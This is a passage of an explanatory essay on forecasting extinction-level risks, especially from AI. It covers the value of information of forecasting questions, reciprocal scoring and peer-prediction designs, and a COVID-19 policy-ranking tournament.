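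Skeptics' forecasts were so low that they could not consistently think a large increase was likely. A forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so someone at 0.1% cannot think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to resolve much of the disagreement, because if one were, they would already disagree less.

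An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows that this last argument isn't quite right. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so learning whether it happened would end their dispute almost completely. The real participants would still disagree even after a bad result from METR, with the median concerned participant at 25% and the median skeptic at 1%.

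The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can provide little evidence about how long people would stay in charge after powerful AI arrives.

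Some high-scoring cruxes would also be of little use to a government as warnings, because it would be waiting for somebody else to notice the evidence. The skeptics' top question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk, and one of the concerned group's best was whether respected alignment researchers would.

### Informative questions and useful ones

VOI is based on what people say would change their minds, and they may be wrong about that. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed their superforecasters again in early 2024 and found that the average forecast had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates, although none of the events they were asked about in that survey had happened. News in the meantime or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

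Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many of the forecasters at first gave answers implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The researchers could catch that mistake, but they had no way to check whether an event was a sign of danger. They suggest asking participants again as the questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. This would test how well forecasters can predict their own updates, but a forecaster could update as predicted and still be wrong about what the event means.

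A government also can't tell from a high VOI what to do about the event. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster who thinks AI regulations would help might still become more worried if the United States passed them, because their passage would suggest that AI had become alarming.

Decision theorists define "value of information" differently, as the amount by which information improves the expected result of a decision. An answer that could not change the decision therefore has no value. Suppose, in the earlier AI tree, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and that a safeguard would certainly prevent it.

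- If the safeguard costs 5, a government that doesn't know the answer to the software question should buy it, because the expected loss without it is 7.4. A government that knows the answer can buy it only if AI passes, and accept an expected loss of 1.4 if AI fails. Its average cost falls from 5 to 3.2, so the answer is worth 1.8.
- If the safeguard costs 1, the government should buy it either way. If it costs 20, the government should never buy it. The answer is worth nothing in both cases.

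The question removes 11% of the uncertainty whatever the safeguard costs. One skeptic in the debates made the same point about real policy, writing that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance. For someone with that view, the dispute between the two camps doesn't affect the decision.

The percentage scale can also mislead policymakers about the size of a change. A forecaster who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has moved by about 5% of their maximum. One who goes from 15% to 18% has moved by less than 1%, although their estimate has risen by thirty times as many percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think doublings at the low end often matter more. That is reasonable for studying beliefs, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the absolute numbers.

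McCaslin and colleagues recommend a longer process to make forecasts useful. After finding good questions and forecasting the answers, researchers would ask which policies reduce the risk and at what cost, take the results to policymakers, and use their reactions to choose the next questions. The 2024 study covered only the first step.

### The cost of finding good questions

Even that first step took a lot of time. At 20 minutes per question, each person would have needed 25 hours to rate all 75. Experts were happy to give interviews but much less keen to rate questions afterward, so for the one-minute round the researchers asked colleagues to guess what worried experts would say. The colleagues guessed poorly. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. McCaslin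 and colleagues now suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work.

Language models can already write questions that resolve cleanly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, search the web, and draft questions for other agents to check. The system kept 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts. The researchers estimate that about 96% of these could be resolved as written, compared with about 92% of questions on Metaculus. But they wanted questions for testing AI forecasters, and treated relevance to decisions as secondary because it depends on who is deciding.

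Bosse and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring whether a question is informative. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions to help forecast the main one, and a model researched and forecast them. When the final forecaster was given these forecasts and the research behind them, its Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the extra research, which the model did two days after the original work. Still, the main questions resolved within about three months, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened.

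Nobody can run that test on extinction by 2100, so Karger and colleagues would use reciprocal scoring to judge the trees and to decide which questions are worth asking.

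## Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into two teams that can't talk to each other, and ask both teams the same question. They pay each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. They can pay as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100, a policy that no government will adopt, or which of two conditional trees is more useful.

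Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, list John Maynard Keynes among their predecessors. He compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. He meant this as a criticism, because the contestants ignore their own taste. Karger and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by choosing forecasters carefully. If the forecasters on the other team are good at finding the truth and trying to find it, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth too.

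### When honest work pays

In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

A set of answers is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. This game has three simple equilibria, in which everybody says 0, everybody says 100 million or everybody says 500 million. If Anna and Bob both say 0, Charlie loses the prize by saying anything else, however good his model is.

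Two assumptions rule out the lazy equilibria. First, Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that somebody does, though not necessarily who. Second, everyone believes that serious work leads to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then match Anna only by doing the work themselves, and they will if the prize is worth more to them than the effort.

The second assumption is hard to accept for existential risk. In the persuasion tournament, the estimates of AI specialists and superforecasters were still far apart after months of discussion. Bob could research the question thoroughly and still fail to predict Anna's answer. A well-known published estimate might be a better guide to her answer than his own research.

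Karger and colleagues also accept that real forecasters could put in little effort or cheat. To encourage effort, they would recruit people who value their reputations, require visible contributions to team discussions, and hold a separate contest for the best written reasoning. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, so they suggest that organizers hide who is on which team and monitor the discussions. Organizers could also use more than two teams and score people against randomly chosen members of other teams.

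Private information is a harder problem, because someone who finds an important article in an obscure language gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as the remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the chance that they all miss it rises to 28% with a dozen people per team, as in their own policy study, and to about 60% with 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it. Whoever finds the article also has to persuade enough teammates to move the team's median.

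### The pull of common opinion

Karger and colleagues also give a formal model. A forecaster spends effort e to get a signal θᵢ about the true value θ. The signal is right on average and has variance 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The forecaster then reports f and receives a utility of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's reports, C(e) is the cost of effort, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what they expect others to say:

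f = [α/(α + π)] × E(θ | θᵢ) + [π/(α + π)] × E(f̄ | θᵢ).

(The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which the 2022 version restores.)

Each forecaster in this model knows nothing about θ except their own signal, so their best guess at the truth is θᵢ. If everyone else reports their signal, the forecaster's best guess at the average report is also θᵢ. The two terms are equal, so the forecaster reports θᵢ, which is the honest answer.

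Real forecasters have a lot of information in common, such as published estimates and historical frequencies. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that when people are rewarded for agreeing, they give shared information too much weight, because it helps them predict both the truth and each other.

Suppose everyone starts from a shared estimate of 1%, and one forecaster's research points to 5%. The two are equally precise, so the honest estimate is 3%. Suppose also that forecasters care equally about truth and agreement, and that each puts a weight of k on their own signal and 1 − k on the shared estimate. Half of k comes from wanting to be right, which calls for a weight of 1/2. The other half comes from wanting to agree. A forecaster's signal moves their guess about other people's signals by only half as much, and the others pass on only a share k of what they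 learn. So

k = (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × k/2), which gives k = 1/3,

and the forecaster reports 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 5% = 2.3%.

Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because they all shade their answers in the same direction. If they cared only about the prize, they would ignore their research and could all report the original 1%. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage effort, but a larger π also makes forecasters shade their answers more. An organizer can't easily correct for this afterward, since nobody observes α.

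Economists have designed other payments that avoid rewarding simple agreement. If a website pays a diner for matching another diner's review, she should praise a bad meal at a popular restaurant, because the other diner probably liked the food. Under the peer-prediction method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the website instead uses her review to forecast the other one and pays her according to the forecast's accuracy. A bad review might raise the forecast chance of another bad one from 10% to 30%. If she also believes the chance is 30% after her meal, she does best by telling the truth. But the website has to know these probabilities in advance, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that honesty is only one equilibrium among many. Diners can sometimes earn as much by all writing the same thing.

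In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give an answer and predict how common each answer will be. The scoring favors answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so they expect to gain by stating it. The organizer doesn't need to know the probabilities.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market designed to counter the pull toward a common prior. People forecast one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The organizers score the earlier forecasts against the final one and pay the last few people a flat fee. Private evidence is worth using because later forecasters can infer it from the numbers and take it into account. The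 scored forecasters are paid for improving on the previous forecast, so if they all repeat the same number, they earn nothing.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough forecasters and they are all rational, have a common prior, and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. The last condition fails if the forecasters' reading overlaps in ways they don't know about. The researchers also say that experiments with peer prediction in general have been limited and had mixed results.

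More recent work builds on these designs. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders can submit evidence with or without a forecast, which would give a policymaker some of the reasons behind a forecast. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, which score higher when their answers help judges predict the other participants' answers.

### A test with known answers

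Karger and colleagues first tried reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. On June 4 and 5, 2021, they asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly divided the 1,284 people who passed their checks into three groups. In the Brier group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a separate panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. In the control group, five people would win at random.

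For each question, participants gave five numbers, from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The main measure of accuracy is the squared error of the middle number, and the second measure uses all five. The table gives medians in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower values mean greater accuracy.

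| Group | Main measure | Second measure | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group on the main measure (p = .40) but worse on the second (p = .03). Both groups beat the controls on both measures.

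The second result probably matters less than its p-value suggests. The measure used adds up the squared distances of all five numbers from the outcome, so a wide range worsens the score even when it reflects the forecaster's real uncertainty. Judging by group medians, the reciprocal group gave wider ranges than the Brier group on eight of the ten questions and narrower ranges on none.

A larger limitation is that, unlike in Anna, Bob and Charlie's game, participants predicted a panel that wasn't trying to predict them. They therefore had no lazy equilibrium to fall into, and the instructions told them that the best way to win was to be accurate. Anybody could also look up good data on the questions. The study shows that a prize for matching experts can motivate people about as well as a prize for matching reality, but not that two teams predicting each other would settle on the truth about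 something obscure.

The prizes were not ideal for either group. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that when only the top scorers win, people can improve their chances of winning by distorting their forecasts, even though this worsens their expected score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing peer-prediction method guarantees honesty under such uneven rewards without strong assumptions. They designed one that does when each person's information is a yes or no.

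There is better evidence that peers' forecasts can be used to measure a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event with a true chance of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% scores badly against the outcome, but well against skilled peers whose combined forecast was 4%. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues tested this idea on real forecasting data using a method called *WOMAC*, which scores people against the best combination of their peers' forecasts. These scores predicted people's later performance better than scores against outcomes did. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a superforecaster, also reports that scores based on other forecasters identify skill almost as well as scores based on results, which take around 100 questions to become reliable. But *WOMAC* uses outcomes to learn which peers to trust, and researchers won't have outcomes for extinction.

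### Ranking pandemic policies

Reciprocal scoring is most useful for policy questions, because ordinary conditional forecasts mix up a policy's effects with the circumstances in which governments adopt it. Suppose a pandemic wave is equally likely to be severe or mild. A severe wave would kill 400,000 people without a mask mandate and 360,000 with one, while a mild wave would kill 200,000 without a mandate and 180,000 with one. The government would impose a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. Accurate forecasters should expect 324,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 240,000 if there isn't. A minister comparing the two numbers would conclude that the mandate causes 84,000 extra deaths, although it cuts deaths by a tenth in either kind of wave.

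Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else held equal, so the adoption isn't evidence of how bad the pandemic is. In this example, forecasters would expect 270,000 deaths with an immediate mandate and 300,000 without one. An ordinary tournament can't score such a forecast unless the government does adopt the policy immediately.

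In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried this with two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill in 2020, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies, two of which combined others. They also made forecasts for 2021 under five of the policies. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

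The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, about 48,000 in 2020. This was less than the sum of their estimates for the three measures separately, since people who stay at home need masks less. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent no deaths in 2020.

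The only forecasts that anyone could check were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported about 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, a total the country had passed by the end of September. The policy estimates could still be roughly right, but forecasters who expected a much smaller epidemic may also have underestimated how many lives the policies could save.

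Agreement between the teams is therefore not strong evidence that they were right. They had read many of the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place it gave to bans on large gatherings. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their version of the order was stricter than most American ones.

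In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander suggests that the scientists measured what the orders added to other restrictions, while the forecasters estimated the total effect. He also says that a perfect match with the best study wouldn't have impressed him much, because the forecasters could have copied its results.

After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven (37%) said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The model leaves out this pull toward common opinion.

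### Questions about extinction

Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 to "shadow" every long-run question by having forecasters both answer it and predict another team's answer, so they could get feedback within days instead of decades. They expect forecasters to be more careful if they know they will be scored soon. Their guesses about how quickly accuracy declines imply that forecasters looking 25 years ahead would keep 59% of their short-run accuracy with reciprocal scoring and 24% without it. But the feedback only shows how well each team predicts the other's opinions, so both teams could improve without learning anything about the risk.

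The persuasion tournament used a form of shadowing for questions about the years after 2030. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Their reciprocal scores depended on the second task. This gives people less reason to shade their own forecasts toward common opinion, but no direct reward for accuracy in those forecasts.

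People who scored well tended to think the risks were lower. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. For AI experts the figures were 0.24% and 3%, though their top fifth was only five people.

The lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Karger and colleagues reported in 2025 that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. If participants assumed that others thought as they did, those whose views were close to the group's would have scored well without any special insight.

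The 2022 proposal also includes tournaments to rank policies by absolute risk mitigation. For a policy M and a catastrophe X, this is

P(X if M is not adopted) − P(X if M is adopted).

Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts for a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. Governments could then divide each reduction by its cost to find the cheapest ones, though they would also have to consider their budgets. Suppose one policy costs $1 million and lowers a risk by one percentage point, while another costs $100 million and lowers it by two. The first lowers the risk by far more per dollar, but a government that has $100 million to spend and can choose only one should prefer the second.

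Two teams would estimate these effects on each branch of a conditional tree, again assuming immediate adoption, so that researchers could see where the teams disagreed. Karger and colleagues warn that teams that agree may share a misconception, and that this danger is greatest for policies because no outcome can correct the estimates.

Researchers could use simulated worlds to measure how often this happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a benchmark that copies a saved simulation at the moment of the forecast, makes one change, runs the altered world forward and scores forecasts against what happens there. Two teams could rank policies in such a world, and researchers could check whether the teams were right when they agreed. Researchers could also simulate many rare disasters instead of waiting for a real one. Success in a simulation wouldn't guarantee success on real risks. Karger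 and colleagues point out that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer skills, even between problems that differ only on the surface.
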